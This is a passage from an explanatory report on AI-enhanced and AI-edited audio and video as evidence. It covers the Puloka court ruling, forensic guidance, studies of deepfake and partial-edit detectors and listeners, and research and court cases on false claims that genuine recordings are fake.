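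A picture can look more realistic but be less accurate. Suppose a pixel was equally likely to have been 40 or 60. A guess of 50 is always wrong by 10, giving an average squared error of 100. Picking 40 or 60 at random always gives a realistic value, but it is wrong by 20 half the time, giving an average squared error of 200. Resch's column for defence lawyers, *When AI Invents the Pixels*, describes a related 2024 proof that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty already present in the problem.

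### The enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

A court in King County, Washington, considered these differences in the case of Joshua Puloka, who faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he claimed he had tried to calm a confrontation and had fired in self-defence. A bystander's iPhone recorded about ten seconds of the shooting. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* says the video came from Snapchat, so the app may already have compressed it.

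The original clip was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted to show the jury a processed version. Brian Racherbaeumer, a film-maker who had worked with video since 1993, had run the clip through Topaz Video AI and then Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that the original had low resolution, motion blur and blocky edges, and that Topaz had added sharpness and definition. He acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He didn't know what videos Topaz's developers had used to train the software or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

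The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who taught at the FBI National Academy. Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024) summarises his objections. Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. It had added and removed information and altered shapes and colours. It had also removed the compression traces that show which frames were stored as complete pictures and which relied on data from neighbouring frames.

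The number of pixels, which accounts of the case emphasise, proves little by itself. Making a frame four times as wide and four times as high always produces 16 times as many pixels, even with the bicubic method that Fredericks accepted. The important difference is how the software sets their values. Fredericks said the older methods give reproducible results in several approved programs. He also cited SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022), which warns that what machine-learning software did can be hard to identify and repeat.

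Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. He applied the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a party using a novel scientific method to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Film-makers used Topaz widely, but McCullough held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. He found that they had not peer-reviewed Topaz, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* adds that the defence offered no appellate decision or publication approving such evidence.

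McCullough also excluded the video under Washington's rules on expert evidence and unfair prejudice. He wrote that it "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and that admitting it could confuse the issues and muddle eyewitness testimony. According to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024), he feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the AI model. Both sides used the original clip instead. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he received a life sentence without parole.

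The ruling leaves room for a better-tested tool. McCullough decided that the defence had not shown Topaz to be reliable, and the published accounts don't mention either side giving an error rate for it. Newman (2024) reports in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually. Resch wrote in January 2026 that no published American decision had yet approved generative enhancement of video as trial evidence. But trial rulings often go unpublished, and *Puloka* doesn't bind other courts.

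### What the forensic guidance allows

SWGDE allows AI in audio enhancement. Its 2025 guidance lists trained neural networks, alongside older methods such as adaptive filters, as possible treatments for wind, rustling clothes, broadband noise and overlapping voices. The guidance doesn't distinguish between predictive and generative networks.

This omission matters because listening for speech in the residue (the original recording minus the enhanced version) works poorly with generative tools. When these tools rebuild a voice, the new waveform may not line up with the original even if every word is right. The residue can then contain speech whether or not the software changed a word.

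*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition*, a January 2026 document hosted by NIST, the American standards agency, warns that generative tools can distort a face or, worse, produce a convincing face with the wrong features. In one example, a facial recognition system matched an unprocessed security-camera image to the right person's police photograph, though with a low score. After AI processing changed the shape of the mouth and added detail around the eyes, the right person no longer appeared among the candidates. Processing can also give the wrong person a high score.

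The document doesn't ban these tools, and it acknowledges that processing may sometimes put the right person on the candidate list. It tells users to apply extreme caution and to compare any candidate with the original image, not the AI version.

### Arguments for using AI methods

Examiners who want to use AI tools can answer some of the objections in *Puloka*. They can measure a network's errors on recordings whose contents they know, even if they don't know how the network works. To answer the complaint about reproducibility, they can keep a copy of the model and fix its settings and random starting point, so that another laboratory gets the same result. A fixed model can still repeat the same wrong word, however, and results may not be reproducible at all with an online service that updates its model without notice.

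They can also argue that some computed detail is unavoidable. Forensic Focus' *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis* points out that correcting a video's proportions requires interpolation, and that screens often interpolate to display a picture. This is a good defence of interpolation, but it doesn't show that the detail a trained network adds is equally safe.

Another safeguard is to use enhanced material only as a lead. If an AI tool suggests a number plate, the police can look for the car and then rely on other evidence. A wrong guess does less harm there than in front of a jury, provided that somebody checks it. Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, warns that police reports may never mention the AI step, which would leave the defence unable to challenge it. An examiner who has seen a sharpened face may be too ready to find the same person in the blurred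 original, so a colleague who hasn't seen the AI version should make that comparison.

Phones process recordings before saving them. Most camera sensors measure only red, green or blue at each point, so software calculates the other two colours. A phone may also combine several exposures, reduce noise and sharpen edges. In 2023, a Samsung user photographed a blurred picture of the Moon on a computer screen, and the phone added detail that the picture didn't contain. Samsung acknowledged that it used AI to improve pictures of the Moon.

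Audio can also contain generated detail. When part of an internet call is lost in transmission, the receiving software commonly fills the gap with sound based on the speech before it. In 2020, Google introduced a neural network that does this in its Duo calling app. Even an unedited recording of a call may therefore include sound that the speaker never made.

The iPhone that filmed the Puloka shooting also used proprietary software, and neither side's experts could have inspected all of it. But the phone processed the video before there was a dispute, and nobody chose the settings to help one side. Witnesses could also compare the clip with what they remembered. Processing inside a phone is a reason to be careful with the smallest details of an original recording, but it doesn't justify adding more guesses with AI enhancement.

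### Testing whether a tool is fit for evidence

To test an enhancer for the auditor's call, an examiner could record people in a quiet room reading sentences, including pairs such as "I did approve it" and "I did not approve it". The examiner would add traffic noise at the level heard in the call, pass the sound through a similar telephone and recorder, and then enhance it using the software version and settings planned for the case. One group of listeners would transcribe the noisy versions and another the enhanced ones, with neither group seeing the script.

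The examiner should count wrong words separately from words that listeners couldn't make out, because listeners know when they've missed a word but can't tell that a clear word is wrong. The examiner should also run the enhancement tool on traffic noise that contains no speech, since any word in the output must have been invented.

The test has to be large enough to detect rare errors. If listeners find no wrong words among *n* independent test words, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A tool that makes no errors on 300 words could therefore still get one word in 100 wrong. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the examiner would need about 3,000 words without an error. The result would apply only to similar voices, languages and noise levels, since a tool that works when speech has three times the power of the noise may fail when the two are equal.

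A similar test for video would start with sharp footage that shows what each person is holding. The tester would reduce it to the quality of the disputed clip, then enlarge one copy with the AI tool and another with bicubic interpolation. Analysts who hadn't seen the sharp footage would then say whether each person was holding a telephone, a pistol or nothing.

A court has reason to consider the enhanced version alongside the original if people identify more words or objects correctly with the tool and rarely report false ones. If they do worse, as listeners in the EARS-WHAM test did, the court should use only the original.

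## How well software and people detect changed words

Anyone who doubts an enhanced copy can check it against the original recording, but someone who has only an altered file must listen carefully or run it through a detector. Detectors find most edits made with the software they were trained on, but they often miss edits made with other software or covered by noise. In published tests, unaided listeners have scored between chance and about 73%, though nearly all of these tests used wholly synthetic clips.

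### What a detector learns from its training examples

Most current detectors start with a large neural network, such as WavLM-Large or XLS-R, that has learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. This network turns each short slice of sound into about a thousand numbers. Developers then train a smaller network on labelled examples of genuine and altered speech to convert those numbers into a score for how likely the sound is to have been altered. Some detectors give one score for the whole recording. Others score every frame, a slice of perhaps 20 or 160 milliseconds, to show which parts were altered, a task called localisation.

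As in speaker verification, the user has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags speech that scores above it as edited. A lower threshold catches more edits but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of altered material the detector misses equals the share of genuine material it flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

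Nobody tells the network which signs to look for, so it uses whatever separates the two groups in its examples. For years, many of those examples came from PartialSpoof, a collection of real speech in which software had replaced some stretches with synthetic speech. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022) acknowledges that the software made these replacements without regard to the meaning of the sentence or the sounds on either side. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey of partial editing that detectors trained on such material tend to rely on the joins, which infilling editors largely smooth away.

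### Why training on spliced speech failed in the PartialEdit study

In the PartialEdit study, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They edited speech from the same collection of real recordings as PartialSpoof, so different source recordings can't easily explain the results. They made the edits with VoiceCraft, SSR-Speech and two versions of Audiobox, a successor to Voicebox. They used 20 speakers for training, 20 for tuning and another 68 for testing.

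The table gives equal error rates for whole clips, both for the editors' full codec output and for the pasted edits, in which only the new word came from the editor.

| Detector trained on | Tested on PartialSpoof | Tested on full codec output | Tested on pasted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 2.55% | 12.95% | 23.72% |
| Full codec output | 14.54% | 0.13% | 27.59% |
| Pasted edits | 23.06% | 0.41% | 2.14% |
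| PartialSpoof and pasted edits | 3.00% | 0.64% | 2.61% |

The detector trained on spliced speech misclassified almost a quarter of the pasted edits. These edits also had joins, but the editor had generated each new word to suit its surroundings, which probably made the joins fainter. The detector trained on full codec output was nearly perfect on similar clips but failed badly on pasted ones. It had apparently learned to recognise codec traces spread over a whole clip, and pasting confines those traces to one word.

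Codec traces can also mislead software that locates edits. The researchers trained one localiser on pasted SSR-Speech edits and untouched speech labelled as genuine. Its error rate per frame was 3.57% on similar edits. On full codec output, where the unchanged words carried the same traces as the new one, the rate was 47.14%, close to guessing. Another localiser, whose training included codec-processed speech labelled as genuine, had an error rate of 5.30% on the full output.

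Training a localiser on several editing programs helped it find edits made by those programs. A localiser trained on only one version of Audiobox had an error rate of 0.11% on that version and 22.35% on VoiceCraft. One trained on all four programs in the study averaged 2.77%, but the study did not test it on a fifth.

### Deletions and the F1 score

Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, broke the PartialEdit results down by type of edit. Their November analysis used the VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech edits and a method from *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning* (2026) that reduces the network's reliance on joins. The method trains the network to recognise whether a frame lies at the start, middle or end of an altered stretch, so it has to learn what the inside of the stretch sounds like.

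A localiser using features from WavLM-Large had an equal error rate of 0.75% on VoiceCraft edits and 3.78% on SSR-Speech edits. The SSR-Speech edits were harder to detect even though they contain a hidden watermark, which a general localiser isn't designed to read.

Fursule and colleagues also reported F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged frames that were altered. Recall, *R*, is the share of altered frames that the software flagged.

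F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose SSR-Speech deletes "not" from the auditor's call and generates about a quarter of a second of new sound at the join, affecting two frames. If the localiser flags both frames and one genuine frame next to them, recall is 1, precision is 2/3 and F1 is 80%. A single wrong frame lowers the score this much because the edit is so short.

F1 fell from 96.42% with VoiceCraft to 79.15% with SSR-Speech for deletions, but only from 99.10% to 93.52% for substitutions. Whether an edit reversed the meaning of a sentence made little difference. Fursule and colleagues did not identify the cause of the drop for deletions, but the possibilities they list include the length of the edits and the smoothness of the joins. The deletions are also an unusual sample, because the PartialEdit team set out to make only substitutions. Fursule and colleagues found the deletions by comparing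 transcripts, so these may be cases in which the language model dropped a word when prompted to change one.

These error rates are low partly because the training and test edits came from the same two editors. They are also measured per 160-millisecond frame, whereas a court or an employer wants to know about a whole recording. The auditor's 12-minute call has 4,500 such frames. If the software wrongly flagged 0.75% of the frames in an untouched call of that length, it would flag about 34, and at 3.78% it would flag about 170. Software can ignore isolated flags, but then it is more likely to miss an edit that affects only two frames.

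### Detectors that answer in words

Deleted words leave no frame to flag. To handle them, Xue and colleagues built a system in January 2026 that uses an audio language model, which takes sound and text as input and writes text. Given a recording and a written question about it, the model can reply that certain words were added, deleted or modified. As a hint, the model also receives a suspicion score for each word from an ordinary frame detector.

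The system was trained and tested on about 140 hours of English and Chinese material made for the purpose with six neural editors, including 16,557 deletions. The test included two editors that were not used in training. The system's equal error rate for whole clips was 8.37%. Without the hints from the frame detector, the rate rose to 35.80%, so the language model depends heavily on the older kind of detector.

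The system's accuracy was 95.2%, but a program that always answered "edited" would have scored about 88%, because that share of the test clips was edited. The stronger result is that the system outperformed four frame-based detectors when the editing method changed. When the researchers trained it only on PartialSpoof and tested it on neural edits, its equal error rate was 19.08%, while the other detectors' rates were between 38% and 51%.

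When a word has been deleted, the system has to infer it from the rest of the sentence. "I did approve the payment" could have lost "not", "just" or "already", or nothing. An investigator can use the suggested word as a reason to look for the original recording, but shouldn't treat it as recovered speech.

The deletions in these tests also came from neural editors, so the published error rates are of little use for judging how well software detects the simplest forgery, a plain splice with no synthetic speech. An examiner would still have to look for the join by hand.

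### Unfamiliar editors, noise and compression

Forgers can use an editor that the detector's developers have never seen. Tseng, Fursule and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, tested this with five speech generators and 12 languages. A localiser trained on PartialSpoof had per-frame error rates of 42% to 52% on their English clips. When they trained localisers on four generators at a time and tested each on the fifth, error rates ranged from about 15% to 38%, compared with 0.8% to 17% for a localiser trained on all five. A change of language usually raised error rates less. A localiser trained on English edits from one generator had an average error rate of 2.25% across the 12 languages, although its rate on Chinese was 14.81%.

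Noise greatly increased errors even with a familiar generator. One localiser had an error rate of 0.65% on clean speech. When Tseng and colleagues added faint noise, with about 1/300 of the speech's power, the rate rose to 13.59%. Noise as powerful as the speech raised it to 35.25%, and simulated echo raised it to 29.26%. Removing all sound above 4,000 Hz, roughly as a telephone line does, raised it only to 0.81%. In the auditor's call, the traffic noise would therefore probably cause more errors than the telephone line.

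Huang, Kuo and colleagues had more encouraging results in an earlier study, *Detecting the Undetectable* (2025). They rebuilt Voicebox and trained a detector on its edits. After MP3 compression or added noise, the detector could still tell fairly reliably whether a clip contained an edit, but heavy noise made it much worse at finding the edited frames. The training and test edits came from the same system, so the test didn't combine noise with an unfamiliar editor.

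Compression can also make genuine speech look fake. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, studied detectors of wholly synthetic recordings, including the design that the PartialEdit team used. On one collection, that detector's equal error rate rose from 7.46% before compression to 9.22% after ordinary compression to 96,000 bits a second and 27.43% at 12,000. It averaged 25.43% after compression with neural codecs, which some calling services use to save bandwidth.

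Detectors trained to treat codec traces as a sign of fakery did worst. One detector's error rate rose from 1.01% to an average of 51.2% after neural compression, and Abdullah and colleagues found that such systems often flagged real speech that had only been compressed. They instead trained detectors on compressed and uncompressed versions of the same clips, to teach them to ignore the codec. This cut the average error rate after neural compression from 28.67% to 12.77%, although the tests used the same seven codecs as the training.

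### Conversations with several speakers

Most test clips contain one person speaking for a few seconds. In *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations*, Roy (2026) tried to find synthetic passages in one-minute conversations by scoring overlapping two-second windows with an existing detector. He measured success partly by intersection over union, which redaction software also uses for boxes around faces. Here it measures how much the marked stretches of time overlap with the altered ones, and a score of 1 means they match exactly.

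The score was 0.90 on conversations that Roy assembled from separate clips. When he then used real meetings, the software wrongly flagged under 2% of the genuine speech. But when he replaced about three seconds of a person's speech with a clone of their voice, the main detector missed the clone completely in 35 of 40 recordings, and a second detector missed it in 31.

The software also discards any suspicious stretch shorter than two seconds to avoid false alarms, so it could never report a synthetic "whole" lasting a third of a second.

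### Why most flags can be wrong

When altered recordings are rare, most of the recordings that even a good detector flags are unaltered. If 1 recording in 100 is altered and a detector misclassifies 4% of both altered and unaltered recordings, about 80% of the recordings it flags will be unaltered. Both figures are assumptions, since error rates per frame don't show how common altered recordings are or how often a detector misclassifies a whole recording.

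If 100 of 10,000 recordings are altered, a detector that catches 96% of altered recordings and wrongly flags 4% of genuine ones will flag 96 altered recordings and 396 genuine ones. Only about one in five of those 492 flags is correct, so a platform that deleted every flagged recording would mostly delete genuine ones.

A flagged recording is more likely to be altered if there was already good reason to suspect it. A flag multiplies the odds that a recording is altered by the rate at which the detector flags altered recordings, divided by the rate at which it flags genuine ones, which here is 96/4, or 24. If the odds were even before the test, they become 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. The table also shows the results if noise or an unfamiliar editor raises the error rate to 25% for both altered and genuine recordings.

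| Chance of alteration before the test | Chance after a flag, with 4% errors | Chance after a flag, with 25% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 75% |

A pass is also less reassuring when there was already reason to suspect the recording. If, before the test, there was a 50% chance that the recording had been altered, there is still a 4% chance after it passes the better detector and a 25% chance after it passes the worse one.

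The calculation works only if the earlier suspicion rests on separate evidence, such as a witness who heard the manager refuse. If the colleague became suspicious after hearing a click at 7:42 and the detector responds to the same click, the calculation counts one clue twice. A second detector adds little if its developers trained it on the same collection as the first.

### What listeners can and can't hear

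American courts rely on judges and jurors to decide whether a disputed recording is genuine. In a study posted in 2026, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog summarises the study in *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

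Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on audio and below it on video. They tended to accept synthetic audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video as fake. Legal training gave no advantage. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because participants felt surest about the medium they judged worst. They became less confident after the task, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done. The 28 items covered four media, so the audio result rests on few clips.

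Other studies have found that people do somewhat better with sound. The largest, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips and 64.1% of the genuine ones. It also cites an analysis of 56 earlier papers that put accuracy on audio at 62%. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners in an English and Mandarin experiment spotted about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

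In a similar game in 2021, players identified 72.7% of genuine clips as genuine, so listeners may have become more suspicious of real speech. But the 2026 game took its genuine clips from different collections, which could account for some of the fall. Its players were more likely to reject a genuine clip than to accept a fake one, the opposite of what Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found. Listeners' errors therefore seem to depend on the clips and the setting, so a court can't correct for them by assuming that people are always too trusting.

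The players' judgements were weak evidence by the measure used for detectors. They called 71.2% of fake clips fake, but also 35.9% of genuine ones, so one player's verdict of "fake" only about doubles the odds that a clip is fake. The software that Müller and Choong ran alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time, but they built it themselves and trained it partly on their own data.

All these tests used wholly synthetic audio, so listeners had a whole clip in which to notice something odd. There is much less evidence on partial edits. Huang and colleagues asked 17 people to rate how sure they were that each of 60 clips had been edited. Listeners found infilled words harder to spot than words pasted in from separately generated speech. The researchers told them to ignore grammar and meaning, but a colleague of the manager might well notice that "I did approve the payment" was out of character.

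### Using a detector's result in an investigation or a trial

When a detector flags a passage, investigators have good reason to ask for the original recording and to examine that passage first. If they obtain the original, they can compare the two files directly and no longer need the detector. A flag is not enough to justify dismissing the manager or accusing the auditor. If the detector flags nothing, that is not enough to end the inquiry either, especially if the call is noisy or the suspected edit is a single word.

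A trial requires more, because the other side must be able to challenge the result. The examiner should name the version of the software, show that they chose the threshold before testing the disputed file, and give an error rate per recording for similar material. For the auditor's call, similar material means telephone calls with traffic noise, some untouched and some altered with several editing tools or by plain splicing. As in the test of an enhancement tool, even if the software raised no false alarms on 300 untouched calls, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

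A review of software for detecting AI-generated video, announced in ronin4n6labs' *New White Paper* (2026), concludes that current methods don't yet meet forensic standards for documented error rates, reproducibility and decision criteria. Published audio tests have similar gaps, since most report results on research collections rather than casework.

The examiner also has to explain why the software flagged the recording. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) argues that the long lists of numbers inside a neural detector can't provide that explanation. It proposes adding simple measurements of the voice's lowest resonance, which an expert could describe to a jury, though it acknowledges that these don't detect fakes well enough to use alone. An examiner can also support the flag with the manual tests. For example, if the waveform shows a break at 7:42, where the detector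 reports an edit, the court can see the break for itself.

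## What people gain by calling a genuine recording fake

The flaws in inspection that let forged recordings pass also help people deny genuine ones. Detectors and listeners sometimes judge untouched speech to be fake, so it can be hard to prove quickly that a recording is genuine. A person recorded saying something damaging can claim the recording is fake, and may benefit even if few people believe the claim.

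### Chesney and Citron's argument

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). A deepfake is a recording or picture that somebody has generated or altered with AI to show something that didn't happen. Their argument has five steps:

1. Software lets people make convincing recordings of events that never took place.
2. The public learns about this from actual fakes and from warnings about them.
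3. People start to treat forgery as a possible explanation for any recording.
4. Someone embarrassed by a genuine recording can offer that explanation, even if nobody has forged anything.
5. If enough people have doubts, the speaker avoids blame for something they really said or did.

Chesney and Citron pointed out an awkward consequence, which is that teaching the public about deepfakes makes false denials more believable.

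An increase in fake recordings is enough to make false denials more credible. Suppose that everyone impersonated in a fake recording denies it, and that half of the people in genuine recordings deny theirs. If 1 recording in 100 is fake, 1,000 recordings will produce 10 true denials and 495 false ones, so about 2% of denials are true. If 1 in 10 is fake, there will be 100 true denials and 450 false ones, so about 18% are true. Listeners don't know the real share of fakes, so merely believing that fakes are common has the same effect on them.

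The liar can also gain by making the truth expensive to prove. The manager can claim in a few seconds that the auditor's call is a voice clone, but to answer the claim, the company may need the original file, the recorder, the telephone company's records and several days of an examiner's time. The manager gains if the company drops the matter or settles to avoid the cost, even if nobody believes the claim.

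A hypothetical case in the National Law Review shows how hard it can be to prove that a recording is genuine. A victim emails threatening voicemails to the police, and the former partner accused of leaving them says they are deepfakes. The calls came from a blocked number, and the prosecutor has only copies because the victim no longer has the phone. The judge might exclude genuine evidence because of an unsupported claim.

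### False denials of text reports and of video

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report the main experiments on persuasion in *The Liar's Dividend*. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some watched a video of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript.

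The researchers then randomly varied the politician's reply, which they had written themselves. In some versions the politician gave no reply. In others, the politician called the story false and misleading or called the video a deepfake, and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Participants rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

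The table shows how much each kind of claim raised support compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Politician's claim | Text, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.17 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Opponents are behind the story | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

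These effects are small to medium by the usual standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read a transcript and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either false claim. Even supporters of the opposing party became more favourable towards the politician.

False denials seem to have worked less well against video than against text, but the denials themselves also differed. A politician could simply deny a transcript but had to claim that somebody had faked a video, which may sound less plausible. The one success against video came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party feeling was strong. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment. That fits Chesney and Citron's argument about awareness, though the two experiments also recruited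 people from different survey platforms.

It's less clear that the gain depends on the existence of fakes. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, a claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. A plain denial without any mention of misinformation did about as well, and the difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's liars may therefore gain little more than earlier ones did. The false claims had no significant effect on general trust in the media compared with silence. A fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the gain in the one experiment that included it, but that gain had been only 0.08.

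### A newer experiment with video

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested genuine video again and found a much larger effect. They suspected that participants in the earlier work had resisted the deepfake claim partly because some of the videos were familiar. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

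On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants rated one politician 1.4 points higher and the other 1.1 points higher for claiming the video was a deepfake than for apologizing. But the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology confirms the accusation, so the difference may include a drop in ratings from answering honestly as well as a gain from lying. Participants' belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference.

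The ratings of the video itself are more worrying. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning "undecided", people who had read the deepfake claim gave one clip an average of 5.2 and the other 4.1. Even after an apology that accepted the footage as real, the averages were 4.1 and 3.3. Many people were evidently unsure about genuine footage that its subject wasn't disputing.

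Grohmann and colleagues ran their experiment in early 2024, so it too predates current video generators. Neither team tested audio alone, so they did not measure the effect on a recording like the auditor's call.

People may also reject a recording for reasons that have little to do with how it looks or sounds. According to a summary of *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), partisan bias affects judgements of genuine political video more than judgements of fabricated video. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a post in Sudan that contained an AI-generated recording. Distrust of the source appeared in 37% of the comments, and 10.3% mentioned AI. The recording was fake, but commenters who distrusted the source would have had the same reason to reject a genuine one.

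### Unsupported claims of fakery in court

A court can demand reasons from someone who denies that a recording is genuine, which a social media audience rarely does. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the family of a driver who died in a 2018 crash while using Tesla's Autopilot wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about remarks on the system's safety, including some from a recorded 2016 interview. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many famous people, he was the subject of deepfakes. They cited the existence of other fakes as a reason to doubt the recording, but identified no sign that it had been altered.

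Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling". In a tentative ruling, she ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours, reasoning that famous people could otherwise say whatever they liked in public and later disown it. The University of Colorado (2025) describes the episode as an unsuccessful attempt to dismiss a real video. Tesla's position was more cautious, since it let the company avoid confirming the recording without having to show that it was false. The case settled in 2024 before reaching a jury.

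Guy Reffitt took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. At his criminal trial, his lawyer claimed that the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022.

In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the accused was charged with offences including impersonating a police officer and assaulting an officer who had stopped a motorist. CANTECH Law's *That’s not me, that’s a deepfake!* (2026) reports that the officer's body camera and a camera in the police car both recorded the whole encounter. The accused suggested that somebody had altered or deepfaked the footage as part of a police conspiracy to frame him. Justice Brock Jones discussed at length how courts should screen electronic evidence for AI fakery. The second camera matters because a forger would have to alter both recordings and keep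 them consistent.

Judges have good reason to ask for evidence of fakery before the other side has to pay to disprove it, as the draft American rule 901(c) would require. But they shouldn't assume that everyone who alleges fakery is bluffing. Eric Eiswert, the Maryland school principal, was telling the truth when he said he had not made the racist remarks in the clip.

Mistakenly calling a recording fake can also harm the person who shared it. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders removed from their squad by making a deepfake of them vaping. Video experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

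### Whether warnings and labels make people doubt genuine recordings

If awareness of fakes makes false denials more credible, warnings about fakes could have the same effect. Even without a warning, 34.1% of people who watched only genuine videos in an experiment reported in *Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake?* noticed something out of the ordinary, about the same share as among those who saw a deepfake (32.9%).

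Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) note that some of the most widely used measures against misinformation increase scepticism as well as reducing false beliefs. This doesn't seem inevitable. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short, simple lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing trust in the real images. Teaching people how to check a picture is probably safer than telling them only that fakes are everywhere, but this result covers images and may not carry over to speech.

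Labels on AI content have a different side effect. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan studied it in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by showing 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the AI images carried the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, on a scale the researchers converted to 0 to 1.

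Either label lowered the rating of the image that carried it by about 0.09. Seeing labels slightly increased people's trust in unlabelled images, rather than making them doubt those images. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, and the rise was clearer for real photographs (0.024) than for AI images (0.011, not statistically significant).

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments with 11,044 people in total. Labelling only some AI images again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in the posts that carried them, even when their claims were true.

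The main danger for a genuine recording may therefore be a label on the recording itself. If the auditor cleans up the call with an AI tool and a platform marks it as AI content, listeners may trust the manager's words less even though none have changed. Nobody in these experiments heard such a recording, but "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost the same effect on the German participants, which suggests that people treat a label as a general warning, largely regardless of its wording. A label reading "background noise reduced" might do less damage, though that needs testing.

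Doubt can hurt the publisher of a genuine picture too. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Believing the image was AI-generated reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was real.

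Other evidence suggests that calling a recording fake has limited effect. Participants in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) watched a deepfake and then judged the guilt of the person in it. Most relied on what they had seen, even though the researchers had warned them beforehand that it was fake. The framing of the task may explain part of this result, but it suggests that people may also rely on a genuine video after being falsely told it is fake.

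### How undisclosed editing helps a false denial

A false denial is more convincing when part of it is true. Suppose the manager did approve the payment, and the company wants to use the call to prove that the manager lied to the auditor. The auditor reduces the traffic noise and sends the edited recording to the inquiry without mentioning the edit. The manager then claims that the recording is fake and hires an examiner.

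The examiner finds the name of an editing program in the file's header and signs that software processed the whole recording. If the auditor used a neural enhancer, a detector may also flag the voice as synthetic. All of these findings could be correct. The manager can then say that an expert confirmed the recording was edited, and let listeners assume that the words are false too. The auditor seems to be hiding something because they never mentioned the noise reduction. Officials created a similar problem when they described the assembled video from Epstein's jail as "raw".

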